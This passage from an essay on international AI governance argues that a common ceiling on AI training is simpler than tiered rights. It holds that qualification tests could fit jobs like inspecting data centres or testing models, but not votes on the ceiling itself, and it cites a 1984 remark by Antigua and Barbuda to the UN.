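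A common ceiling on training would avoid the conflict more simply, because no state would have a right to build above it, so there would be no upper tier to enter. States could still qualify for particular jobs, such as inspecting data centres or testing models, where incompetence would endanger others and more qualified people make everyone safer. A test for a vote on the ceiling itself is much harder to justify, because a country that could suffer from an AI catastrophe has an interest in where the ceiling is set, whether or not it can guard a data centre. Antigua and Barbuda told the UN in 1984 that it was unjust to expect small states to abide by decisions made without them.
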